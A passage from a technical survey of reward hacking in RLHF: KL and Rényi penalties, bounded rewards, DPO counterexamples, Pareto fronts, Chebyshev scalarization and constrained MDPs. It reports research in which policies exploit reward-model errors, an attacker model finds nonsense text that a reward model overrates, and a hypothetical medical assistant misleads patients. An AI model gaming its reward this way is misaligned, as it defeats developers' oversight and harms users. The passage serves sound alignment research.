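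This is good evidence that these two models do not fail in the way the theorem describes, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The tests also measured the tail of the reward, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues expect heavy tails to be more likely when rewards come from real-world outcomes. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and clipping a trading agent's reward would remove its incentive to avoid enormous losses.

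Light tails are also not enough if error depends on utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility is normally distributed, answers of middling utility have a noisy but unbiased error, and all other answers have no error. Utility and error are both light-tailed, but the highest rewards come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors, so selecting for higher reward never raises average utility above the middling range.

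Independence was also in dispute in the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, which presented an earlier version of the result. One reader asked what happens if utility and error are both heavy-tailed. The reply was that anything could happen, since a KL limit barely restricts the average of a heavy-tailed quantity, and that the independence assumption behind the earlier theorems was "pretty unrealistic". The reader concluded that without independence the theory predicts almost nothing, and that Goodhart's law could be catastrophic, harmless or even beneficial. Those defending the post still expected error to have the heavier tail, because reward hacking so often produces extreme scores, but allowed that a continually updated reward model as capable as the policy might behave differently.

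The reader is right about the general case, but the dispute does not affect the tail example, which requires only heavy-tailed error and light-tailed utility, not independence. The independence assumption supports the reassuring half of the theory, that light-tailed errors are harmless.

Another commenter doubted that the exploits could stay hidden, because a policy must encounter them during training to learn them, and rewards in the millions would stand out in any log. The objection is strong for present methods, since developers can easily inspect a run's highest-scoring answers. The post originally said it could be "impossible" to tell such a policy from the reference model by watching its actions, but now says "difficult".

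### A penalty that grows faster for rare exploits

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio and then takes the logarithm, so a few enormous ratios can dominate it. In the tail example, the ratio is 10^9 on one answer in 1,000, so the average is about 10^6 and the Rényi divergence is about 13.8 nats, compared with 0.02 nats for KL. The paper proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits the gain in reward whenever the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. Many heavy-tailed distributions meet this condition, but power laws do not.

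The researchers tested the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, using a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model for training and a stronger one for evaluation. Ordinary reward models look light-tailed, so the researchers created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. With β = 1 and a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and levelled off.

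In a second test, they trained Qwen3-1.7B as an attacker to find token sequences, including nonsense, that an 8-billion-parameter reward model overrates. Under the KL penalty, the attacker's rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and an independent reward model's score eventually fell. This shows that a modern reward model can give abnormally high scores under attack. The result is consistent with the earlier measurements because the theorem depends on the tail of rewards for the reference model's answers, not the attacker's.

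### What KL penalties did in early experiments

Two years before this theory, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of optimising language models heavily against a reward model. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored their answers.

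The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the curve for reinforcement learning was close to

gold score = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and b was smaller for larger proxies, so better reward models tolerated more optimisation. For best-of-n selection the curve was d × (a − bd), with different constants. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000 answers, about 10 nats.

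In most of these runs β was zero. In the runs that varied the KL penalty, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the initial model, whatever the size of the penalty. A penalty made the policy settle closer to the initial model, so its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping the run early. It also raised the proxy score at any given distance, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. On this evidence, a penalty helps if β happens to stop the policy near the peak gold score, and developers who know where that peak is could stop the run there instead.

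Gao and colleagues warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far each update moves from the previous policy, so even the runs with β = 0 were somewhat constrained. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar amount of optimisation. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

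The gold score fell, although it should have kept rising if the errors were independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on utility, so that answers with very high errors tend to have features people dislike, although they can't exclude heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that if longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

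According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, some recent training recipes with rule-based rewards, including those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, omit the KL penalty because it slows training and may not improve the result. The paper argues that this is risky when the reward comes from a reward model or a language-model judge. It proposes penalising the size of the gradient instead, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where small changes in an answer produce large changes in score. This worked better than a KL penalty in the paper's experiments, but the supporting theory does not rule out exploits that form a broad plateau.

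### Bounding the reward

One way to prevent extreme rewards is to bound the reward. If it runs from 0 to 1, the formula for the best policy shows that no answer can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. At β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, so an exploit with probability 10^−12 could rise to at most about 2 in 100 million. But an exploit that the reference model already produces 1% of the time could still make up most of the policy's answers.

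*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao et al., 2026) proposes a bounded reward called Preference As Reward (PAR). PAR subtracts a reference answer's score from the new answer's score and applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), to the difference. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer. Raising the difference from 0 to 3 points increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.95, but raising it from 3 to 6 adds less than 0.05, so training only weakly pushes the model toward extreme scores.

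They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO on about 33,000 examples and compared several methods. The table gives each method's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 against the model before reinforcement learning, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The last column uses the checkpoint from each run that had the highest win rate on a separate test set.

| Method | Win rate after one pass through the data | Win rate of the best version |
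|---|---|---|
| Unmodified reward | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipping around a running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Rescaling to the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Averaging the weights of several reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

By the end of the run, the model trained on the unmodified reward had become useless, while the PAR model had not. But the best versions from each method were about equally good, so PAR preserved a gain that the other methods also reached but in some cases later lost. Clipping failed even though it limits each reward, probably because the limits rise with the running average. Fu and colleagues say that PAR doesn't raise peak performance and that hacking is unavoidable if training lasts long enough. In practice, PAR gives developers a longer period in which they can safely stop training.

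The KL penalty also helped more in their experiments than in those of Gao and colleagues. Raising its coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate. This is compatible with the early-stopping account, since the penalty can improve a run by holding it back when it would otherwise go far past its peak. In another test with group relative policy optimisation, an algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, the unmodified reward did not lead to hacking, so the collapse in the table depends partly on PPO.

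### Staying where the reward model has data

Penalising distance from the reference model is also an indirect way to keep the reward accurate, because the reward model may be reliable on some distant answers and unreliable on some nearby ones. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead penalises answers for leaving the reward model's training data. The method trains one model to predict both the reward and the next token in that data. If the policy chooses a token that the data does not support at that point in the answer, training gives that choice the lowest possible value. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values, however unlikely they were under the reference model.

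Dai and colleagues used a gold reward model based on Llama3-8B, three proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and Alpaca-7B as the starting policy. When they compared new answers with the starting model's, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs if the answers contained only supported tokens and 58.10% if they did not, where guessing would give 50%. In ordinary training, unsupported tokens became much more common as over-optimisation set in. With the new penalty they stayed rare, and the gold reward kept rising with all three proxies. Policies trained with KL penalties of various strengths began to over-optimise before they had moved as far from the starting model as the new method safely did.

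The method addresses one cause of error, extrapolation beyond the data. The proxy was wrong on one pair in four even among supported answers, and a policy can learn to exploit those mistakes too. Dai and colleagues also note that a gold model is more consistent than people, and that a new prompt may have no supported answer.

### Reward hacking at a small divergence

Errors in the data matter most when the data is sparse. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearrange the formula for the best policy to give the reward. DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward and fits the policy directly to a fixed set of human comparisons, without first training a reward model.

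Rashidinejad and Tian's counterexamples have three possible answers, with true rewards between 0 and 1. In the first, the best answer appears often in the data and a poor one appears very rarely. Human choices are noisy, so a single comparison can easily favour the poor answer by chance. DPO and several related methods then make the poor answer more likely, because no other comparison contradicts the mistake. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that, with a probability of at least about 10%, the trained policy earns over 0.15 less true reward than the best available policy, even though that best policy's divergence from the reference model is bounded. The result holds for every positive β in DPO, and it doesn't depend on heavy tails, because the rewards are bounded.

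In the second counterexample, the reference model is already the best available policy. A good answer that it often gives is rare in the data, and by chance the only comparison involving that answer marks it as the worse one. Training again has a probability of at least about 10% of lowering the true reward by more than 0.1. Both counterexamples are small and artificial, and they concern methods that learn from fixed data without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. But they show that a penalty for leaving a trusted model can fail to preserve its behaviour even when that behaviour was already the best available.

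## How the shape of the Pareto front limits what weights can reach

In the medical assistant example, a developer can get any of the four policies by choosing a suitable weight. But sometimes a policy that a developer has good reason to want does not maximise the sum at any weight, so tuning w cannot produce it.

### Domination and the Pareto front

One policy dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that anyone who always prefers more of one objective when the others stay the same can ignore every policy off the front.

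Plotting each policy as a point, with E on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical axis, shows which of these policies a weighted sum can select. Policies with equal sums lie on a straight line that drops by w/(1−w) points of T for each extra point of E, the same exchange rate as in the loss bound. Higher sums lie on parallel lines further up and to the right, so the best policy for a given weight is the last one the line touches as it moves in that direction. When w is close to 0, the line is almost flat and last touches the policy with the most T. As w approaches 1, the line becomes almost vertical, and the last policy it touches is the one with the most E.

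A point on the front is supported if, at some weight, it is the last point the line touches. An unsupported point sits in a dent in the front, so at every weight the line passes it and then reaches another point.

### A policy that no weight selects

Suppose a system has only three policies.

| Policy | T | E | Sum at w = 0.4 | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
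| B | 0 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Neither A nor B dominates C, since A has less E and B has less T. But the weighted sum for C is 4 at every weight, while the better of A and B always has at least 5, so C is never chosen. As w passes 0.5, the choice switches from A to B and T falls from 10 to 0, the largest loss the bound allows.

If the developers need T to be at least 4 and want as much E as possible, C is the right choice. A weighted sum gives them either A, which has no E, or B, which has no T. Moving the weight closer to 0.5 does not help. If C scored 6 on both objectives, it would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6, and if it scored 5 on both, it would tie with A and B at exactly 0.5. A weighted sum can select a compromise only if it lies on or beyond the straight line between A and B.

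Roijers and colleagues give a similar example about a mining company. One site yields only the first of two minerals, another only the second, and a third yields some of both but less overall. The owner might prefer the third site to serve clients who want different minerals, even though no pair of prices makes it the most valuable. If the owner only wanted to sell the minerals at market prices, a weighted sum would be the correct objective and missing the third site would be no loss. Unsupported points matter when people want something that a fixed exchange rate does not express, such as a floor on T.

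### What random choice changes

Developers can let the system choose between A and B at random. If it follows A 40% of the time and B 60%, its average scores are T = 4 and E = 6, which dominate C. Other proportions give the other points on the line between A and B, which fills in the dent. The attainable averages then form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set also lies in the set.

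Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. This holds because average reward is linear in visit counts, so the attainable averages form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. Each of its corners corresponds to a deterministic policy. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) reaches much the same conclusion for randomised policies, and uses a simple choice among fixed options to show that it can fail for deterministic ones.

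The polytope result assumes the system earns both scores in the same environment. If T came from a simulator and E from live use, the same action might have different consequences in each. Grand-Clément shows that the attainable set is still convex in this case if policies can depend on the full history, but that finding the policy that maximises even an equally weighted sum is NP-hard. An efficient general method is therefore unlikely to exist.

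Even with convexity, developers can't reliably get the 40/60 mixture by choosing w. At w = 0.5, the mixture maximises the sum, but so do A, B and every other mixture of them, all with a sum of 5. Slightly below 0.5, only A maximises the sum, and slightly above it, only B does. The only weight at which the mixture is optimal therefore also makes a policy with no T optimal. To get the mixture reliably, developers have to state a requirement on T itself.

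The mixture also protects behaviour in only one of the three senses. It meets a floor of 4 on average T, with two more points of E than C, but the best policy for T is A. If each policy's scores are the same in every episode, the mixture breaks a floor of 4 for every case. Each episode uses only A or only B, so T is 0 in 60% of episodes, whereas C would score 4 in all of them. Roijers and colleagues note that flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate, and Grand-Clément adds that doctors may find such a policy hard to accept.

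A system can sometimes mix within an episode instead. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from White (1982), each step offers three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two earns (3, 3) every two steps, while repeating the third earns only (2, 2). With discounting, alternating still dominates when the discount factor γ is above 0.5. Alternating involves no chance, so every episode earns the same total, which can satisfy a floor on each episode's total but not a floor on each step. This would suit a tutor who divides a lesson between practice and encouragement, but not a medical assistant, because a true answer to one question does not make up for a false answer to the next.

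### When the attainable set is not convex

The convexity argument assumes that the system can follow any randomized policy. If developers instead run it deterministically, for example by always taking the most likely action, the attainable set is a collection of separate points.

A system that does randomise may still be unable to produce the mixture it needs. To mix A and B, it has to make one random choice and stick to it. Suppose a system makes two choices, each either careful or flattering, and cannot remember the first when it makes the second. It earns T = 10 if both choices are careful, E = 10 if both are flattering, and nothing otherwise. If it is careful with probability p each time, then

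T = 10p² and E = 10(1−p)²

At p = 0.5 it averages 2.5 on each objective, half of what it would get by flipping a single coin between A and B. The attainable averages form a curve that bends inward, and only its two ends are supported. A language model conditions on what it has already written, so it does not have this problem within one answer. But any network with limited memory or capacity may still be unable to represent some mixtures.

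The same example shows how training by small improvements can go wrong. The weighted sum is

10(1−w)p² + 10w(1−p)²

which is lowest at p = w and rises on either side. Training that takes small steps uphill therefore moves towards A if p starts above w, and towards B if it starts below. Let w = 0.4, so that A has the higher sum, 6 against 4 for B. A system that starts at p = 0.3 still ends at B with T = 0, and its sum rises all the way there. Trained on T alone from the same starting point, it would have reached A and a T of 10. Here the weight is on the safe side of the jump, and adding E still destroys everything that T would have secured.

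In some experiments, poor optimisation may explain more of the failure than the shape of the front does. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with a single network that takes the weights as an input. They accept that the attainable set is convex for stochastic policies, so weighted sums should be able to cover the front. Yet on some tasks, several earlier methods found only one or two points on the front.

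They blame adding the objectives together too early. For each action, the training algorithm estimates an advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. If an action is good for one objective and bad for another, the two advantages partly cancel when added. In their tests, this cancellation removed about 60–65% of the signal's total size. Their method processes each objective's update separately before applying the weights, and encourages the network to behave differently under different weights.

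They measured coverage by hypervolume, the area or volume of outcomes that the discovered policies dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. On a two-objective task with a four-legged robot, their method reached a hypervolume of 288,000, compared with 117,000 for the best earlier method. The method still uses a weighted sum, and Ambadkar and colleagues say that it cannot reach concave parts of a front. Their results suggest that a gap among the trained policies is weak evidence of an unsupported point, since better training with the same kind of objective may fill the gap.

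### A penalty with no correct coefficient

An unsupported point can also appear when a system has a continuous range of options. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example with a single number x between 0 and π/2. The task is to minimize cos x, which can be thought of as a model's error, while keeping sin x, the harm it does, at or below a limit ε. Error falls and harm rises as x increases, so the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows. With ε = 0.5, this is x = π/6, where the error is about 0.87.

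Now replace the limit with a fixed penalty and minimise

cos x + c sin x

Proposition 3 in the paper shows what happens for each coefficient c:

- If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where error is 0 and harm is 1, twice the limit.
- If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where harm is 0 and error is 1, the worst possible.
- If c is exactly 1, these two points tie.

No coefficient gives x = π/6, or any other point between the two ends, because the penalised function is concave over the whole range and its minimum is always at an end. With T = −sin x and E = −cos x, the coefficient c is (1−w)/w, so the jump at c = 1 is again at w = 0.5.

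Even setting the penalty coefficient to the Lagrange multiplier at the constrained solution fails. The multiplier here is the rate at which the lowest achievable error falls as the limit is relaxed, and it equals ε/√(1−ε²), or about 0.58. If the error and harm functions were convex, the constrained solution would minimise the penalised problem with this coefficient. In this example, the coefficient leads to x = π/2, and the model breaks the limit.

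Random choice helps here in the same limited way as before. Using x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half gives an average harm of 0.5 and an average error of 0.5, well below 0.87, but half of the uses have a harm of 1. If x stands for the parameters of a neural network, the mixture also requires deploying two networks and choosing between them at random.

The example is deliberately simple and doesn't show how often real training problems have this shape. Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers cannot easily find this out in advance. To check whether the front bends inward near the limit, developers would need to know the best trade-offs there, and finding those means solving the constrained problem.

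### Chebyshev scalarization

A function whose contours are not straight lines can reach into a dent. Chebyshev scalarization (also spelled Tchebycheff) starts from an ideal point (T\*, E\*), which is at least as good as the best attainable value of each objective. It then minimises the largest weighted shortfall from that point:

max{(1−w)(T\* − T), w(E\* − E)}

In the example with three policies, let the ideal point be (10, 10). At w = 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for A and B and 3 for C, so C wins. C also wins for any other w between 0.375 and 0.625. The contours of the largest weighted shortfall are right-angled corners, which can fit into a dent in the front that the straight contours of a weighted sum pass over. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) explain in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* that, with suitable weights, minimising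 the largest weighted shortfall can find any Pareto-optimal solution, whatever the shape of the front.

Taking the minimum of several rewards, as Amodei and colleagues suggested, is similar to Chebyshev scalarization. Grand-Clément shows that a plain minimum can fail to distinguish a good policy from a worse one. The outcomes (1, 2) and (1, 1) both have a minimum of 1, although the first dominates the second. Roijers and colleagues describe a version of Chebyshev scalarization that avoids such ties by adding a very small multiple of the total weighted shortfall.

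If developers can randomize between policies, the result depends on whether they apply Chebyshev scalarization to average scores or to each episode. An even mixture of A and B averages (5, 5), so its largest weighted shortfall is 2.5, compared with 3 for C. Applying the method to averages therefore ranks the mixture above C, even though the mixture gives T = 0 in half of all episodes. If developers calculate the shortfall for each episode and then average the results, the mixture gets 5, because A and B each get 5. This ranks C first, and C meets a floor in every episode.

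For the first method, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that when the objective is any strictly increasing function of K average costs, an optimal policy is always equivalent to a mixture of at most K deterministic, Pareto-optimal policies. With two objectives, a random choice between two such policies is enough.

### Why nonlinear functions are harder to optimise

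Weighted sums are popular partly because they can be computed one step at a time. Combining the two scores at each step and adding up the results gives the same answer as combining the two totals at the end, so an algorithm can work with a single reward at every step. Many standard methods need this property because they use the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation equal to the reward now plus the value of what comes next.

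Chebyshev scalarization is not additive. Roijers and colleagues consider a system that earns (0, 3) at one step and (3, 0) at the next, with equal weights and an ideal point of (3, 3). Its total equals the ideal point, so its shortfall is zero. But each step alone has a weighted shortfall of 1.5, ignoring the tie-breaking term, so an algorithm that scored the steps separately and added the results would give this ideal total a penalty of 3.

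The best action can also depend on rewards the system has already received. Suppose the aim is to maximise the smaller of two totals, and the last action can earn either (4, 4) or (0, 5). After earning (3, 3), the system should take (4, 4), which brings the smaller total to 7 instead of 3. After earning (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), which brings the smaller total to 5 instead of 4. A policy based only on the current situation, and not on past rewards, cannot make both choices correctly.

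A language model scored only on finished answers largely avoids this difficulty, because developers can apply the function to each answer and treat the result as an ordinary reward. The maximum in the formula can still make training unstable. Murillo-González and colleagues explain that only the objective with the largest weighted shortfall affects the gradient, the direction in which training changes the network. When another objective becomes the worst, the gradient can change abruptly. While training follows one objective, the network may also lose features needed for the others.

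Smooth Chebyshev scalarization replaces the maximum with

μ log(exp((1−w)(T\* − T)/μ) + exp(w(E\* − E)/μ))

where μ is a positive number that controls the smoothing. Every objective now has some influence, and those with larger weighted shortfalls have more. According to *Learning Where to Steer* (2026), the smoothed value is always within μ log m of the exact one for m objectives, which is about 0.69μ for two. As μ grows, the function behaves more and more like a weighted sum. In the three-policy example with w = 0.5, C wins only if μ is below about 6, and above that the choice goes back to A or B. Developers who smooth the function heavily to stabilise training can therefore lose the compromise they adopted it to reach.

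### Weighted sums and Chebyshev in experiments

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared these methods on a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid game with a concave front. A submarine searches for treasure and loses a point for every step, and the more valuable treasures are further away. The front has 10 solutions, one for each treasure. They trained Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with 11 different weights for both the weighted sum and Chebyshev scalarization. They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which tracks many undominated outcomes in a single run and needs no weights. The table shows averages over 10 trials.

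| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

The weighted sum found only the two extremes, the nearest treasure and the most distant one. With discounting, these earn (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64), so the choice should jump from one to the other when the weight on treasure passes about 0.30. The weighted sum still reached 97% of the true hypervolume because the two extremes together dominate most of the area, so a high hypervolume doesn't mean that a method has found any compromises.

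Chebyshev scalarization can in principle reach all 10 solutions, but it added only one. Some runs found others earlier in training but then lost them. Part of the reason may be that the algorithm applied the Chebyshev function to the estimated values of individual actions, which Shah and Jeewa note does not guarantee a Pareto-optimal result.

In the second environment, Four-Room, the system collects three kinds of object and nobody knows the true front. The weighted sum did better there than Chebyshev, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49, and it found more solutions. Four-Room has too many situations for Pareto Q-learning to handle, so the method's success on the smaller game does not show that it would work for a large model.

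Murillo-González and colleagues had similar trouble with exact Chebyshev scalarization on a wheeled robot that had to find scattered objects, limit its exposure and explore an area. Averaged over eight sets of weights, the hypervolume was 0.122 for Chebyshev and 0.199 for a weighted sum. Light smoothing of Chebyshev (μ = 0.01) gave 0.125, and heavy smoothing (μ = 10) gave 0.200, almost the same as the weighted sum.

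Their own method, which raises μ when the objectives' gradients conflict and lowers it as training goes on, reached 0.291. But the changing μ seems to account for little of this gain, since the method still reached 0.290 with μ fixed at 5. Without the step that removes the conflicting parts of the gradients, the result fell to 0.187.

In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested smooth Chebyshev scalarization on problems in which a system divides a city's resources among competing demands. They report that it handles non-convex fronts better than weighted sums do, but still does poorly if the front also has gaps. Gaps can arise when an objective stays at zero until output passes a threshold, such as five units. The system often produced too little output to pass the threshold, which used up resources without raising the objective. On another problem, it settled on locally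 good solutions and missed better ones.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity when training language models on mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 54% accuracy when trained on accuracy alone and about 36% when trained on a weighted sum of all three rewards. With smooth Chebyshev scalarization it ended at 44%, at least 10 points below its peak during training. On Qwen3-1.7B, the Chebyshev method improved all three objectives, while the weighted sum lost 20 points of accuracy from its peak.

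## Why a fixed weight does not enforce a constraint

Developers who want to guarantee a minimum level of T can make that minimum a constraint in training and maximise only E. Even if they use the optimal Lagrange multiplier from this constrained problem as the weight on T in a weighted sum, a system trained on that sum can still end up with no T at all.

### The constrained Markov decision process

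Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and affects which state comes next. A constrained Markov decision process has several rewards. One is the objective, and each of the others has a limit that the policy must respect. With one exploitable and one trusted reward, the problem is to

maximise E(π) subject to T(π) ≥ c

where c is the floor.

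Both averages are linear in visit counts, so this is a linear programme, a kind of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The unknowns are the visit frequencies x(s,a), which are visit counts rescaled to add up to 1. If e(s,a) and t(s,a) are the two rewards for taking action a in state s, and c is on the same scale, the programme is to

maximise Σ x(s,a) e(s,a) subject to Σ x(s,a) t(s,a) ≥ c

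The frequencies cannot be negative, and the system can be in a state only as often as episodes start there or earlier actions lead there. Dividing an action's frequency in a state by the total for that state gives the probability of choosing that action there.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, describes how solutions to constrained problems differ from solutions to ordinary ones. With a single reward, there is always a deterministic policy that is optimal wherever episodes start. With a floor, the best policy may have to choose at random, although one floor never requires this in more than one state. Ruling out random choice can make the problem much harder. Even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies two limits is NP-hard.

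The best action in one situation can also depend on how often other situations arise. In Szepesvári's example, episodes start in one of two states, and only the first step counts. In the left state, the system can stay put and earn nothing, or move and earn E = 1 and T = −1. In the right state, it always earns E = 1 and T = 1. Average T must be at least 0. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) works out the case in which three quarters of episodes start on the left. The system may then move in at most a third of those episodes. If only half of episodes started on the left, it could move in all of them. Similarly, a medical assistant that received more routine questions could mislead a larger share of the patients who hold mistaken beliefs and still meet a floor on average accuracy.

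Shakerinava (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, compares constrained problems with a lexicographic ordering of objectives. Optimal policies for the ordering keep many of the convenient properties of a single reward, but those for constrained problems do not.

### The Lagrangian and the scalarization fallacy

The Lagrangian combines the objective and the floor in one expression:

L(π, λ) = E(π) + λ(T(π) − c)

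where λ is the Lagrange multiplier and cannot be negative. If λ is fixed, λc is a constant, so maximising the Lagrangian means maximising E + λT. This is the weighted sum with w = 1/(1+λ). A multiplier of 1 gives equal weights, and a multiplier of 9 gives w = 0.1.

The Lagrangian represents the constraint only if λ can change. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make the Lagrangian as low as possible. If T is below the floor, the opponent can lower the Lagrangian without limit by raising λ. If T is at or above the floor, the lowest value the opponent can reach is E, by setting λ = 0. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem. If some policy keeps T strictly above the floor, there is also an optimal multiplier λ\* at which the highest possible Lagrangian equals the best E that the floor allows.

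A developer who knew λ\* and trained on E + λ\*T would not necessarily get the constrained solution. Szepesvári calls the belief that they would the scalarization fallacy. The constrained solution maximises the sum at λ\*, but other policies may tie with it, and some of them may fall below the floor. Ties are unavoidable whenever only a random policy solves the constrained problem, because a weighted sum always has a deterministic maximiser too.

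A case with one state and two actions shows the problem. Action a gives T = 1 and E = 0, action b gives T = 0 and E = 1, and the floor is T ≥ 0.7. If the policy chooses a with probability p, then T = p and E = 1−p. The best policy is p = 0.7, which earns E = 0.3. The Lagrangian is

(1−p) + λ(p − 0.7) = 0.3 + (λ−1)(p − 0.7)

| Multiplier λ | Weight w on E | Policies that maximise the sum | T |
|---|---|---|---|
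| 0.9 | 0.53 | Always b | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Every policy | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.48 | Always a | 1 |

The optimal multiplier is 1, where the Lagrangian is 0.3, the best E that the floor allows. The multiplier therefore gives the right value for the problem but does not identify which policy to use. Unlike an unsupported point, the desired policy maximises the sum at one weight, but a policy with T = 0 also maximises it at that weight, as with the mixture of A and B earlier.

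Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy breaks even on average, including always playing rock. But an opponent who noticed the constant rock could switch to paper. Similarly, always choosing b is as good as p = 0.7 while λ stays at 1, but if λ rose to 2, the Lagrangian for always choosing b would fall from 0.3 to −0.4, while for p = 0.7 it would stay at 0.3. The constrained solution and λ\* form a saddle point, a pair in which neither side can do better by changing alone.

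The two-action case is typical. With finitely many deterministic policies, most floors fall between the T scores of two of them, so the solution is a mixture. Suppose a hospital requires average accuracy of at least 80. The best mixture of the four policies for the medical assistant uses the gentle policy 7/12 of the time and the agreeable policy the rest, and scores 79.5 for approval. The two policies tie at w = 0.4, so training at that weight could just as well produce the agreeable policy alone, with an accuracy of 73. A slightly smaller weight selects the gentle policy, which exceeds the floor by 5 points but scores only 72 for approval. A developer can therefore meet a floor with a fixed weight by accepting more T than the floor requires. In the two-action case, this would mean giving up all of E.

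Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove a similar result for the wider class of goals that are convex functions of the visit frequencies. One such goal is to explore an environment by spreading visits as evenly as possible. For some of these goals, no fixed reward has exactly the same best policies as the goal, even if the designer knows the optimal multipliers.

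### A monitoring task

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that moves between a base, R0, and two regions it must monitor, R1 and R2. From the base, it must go to one of the regions. From a region, it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. One solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, so that the robot spends a third of its time in each place.

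If fixed rewards replace the two requirements, the robot earns 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2.

- If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the robot returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time. The two regions share the other half, so at least one of them gets a quarter of the time or less.
- If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the robot stays in R1 forever. If λ₂ is above 1 and larger than λ₁, it stays in R2.
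- If both are exactly 1, every step earns the same and every policy is optimal.

The paper leaves out the case in which both weights are equal and above 1, but this case does not help either, because the robot then has no reason to spend time at the base. No weights single out the desired behaviour. When both weights are 1, the desired behaviour maximises the sum, but so does every other behaviour, so the original problem of finding the desired one remains.

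### Adjusting the multiplier during training

Most constrained training methods treat λ as something to learn. They repeat three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its average T.
2. Raise λ in proportion to the shortfall if T is below the floor, or lower it in proportion to the excess if T is above, but never below zero.
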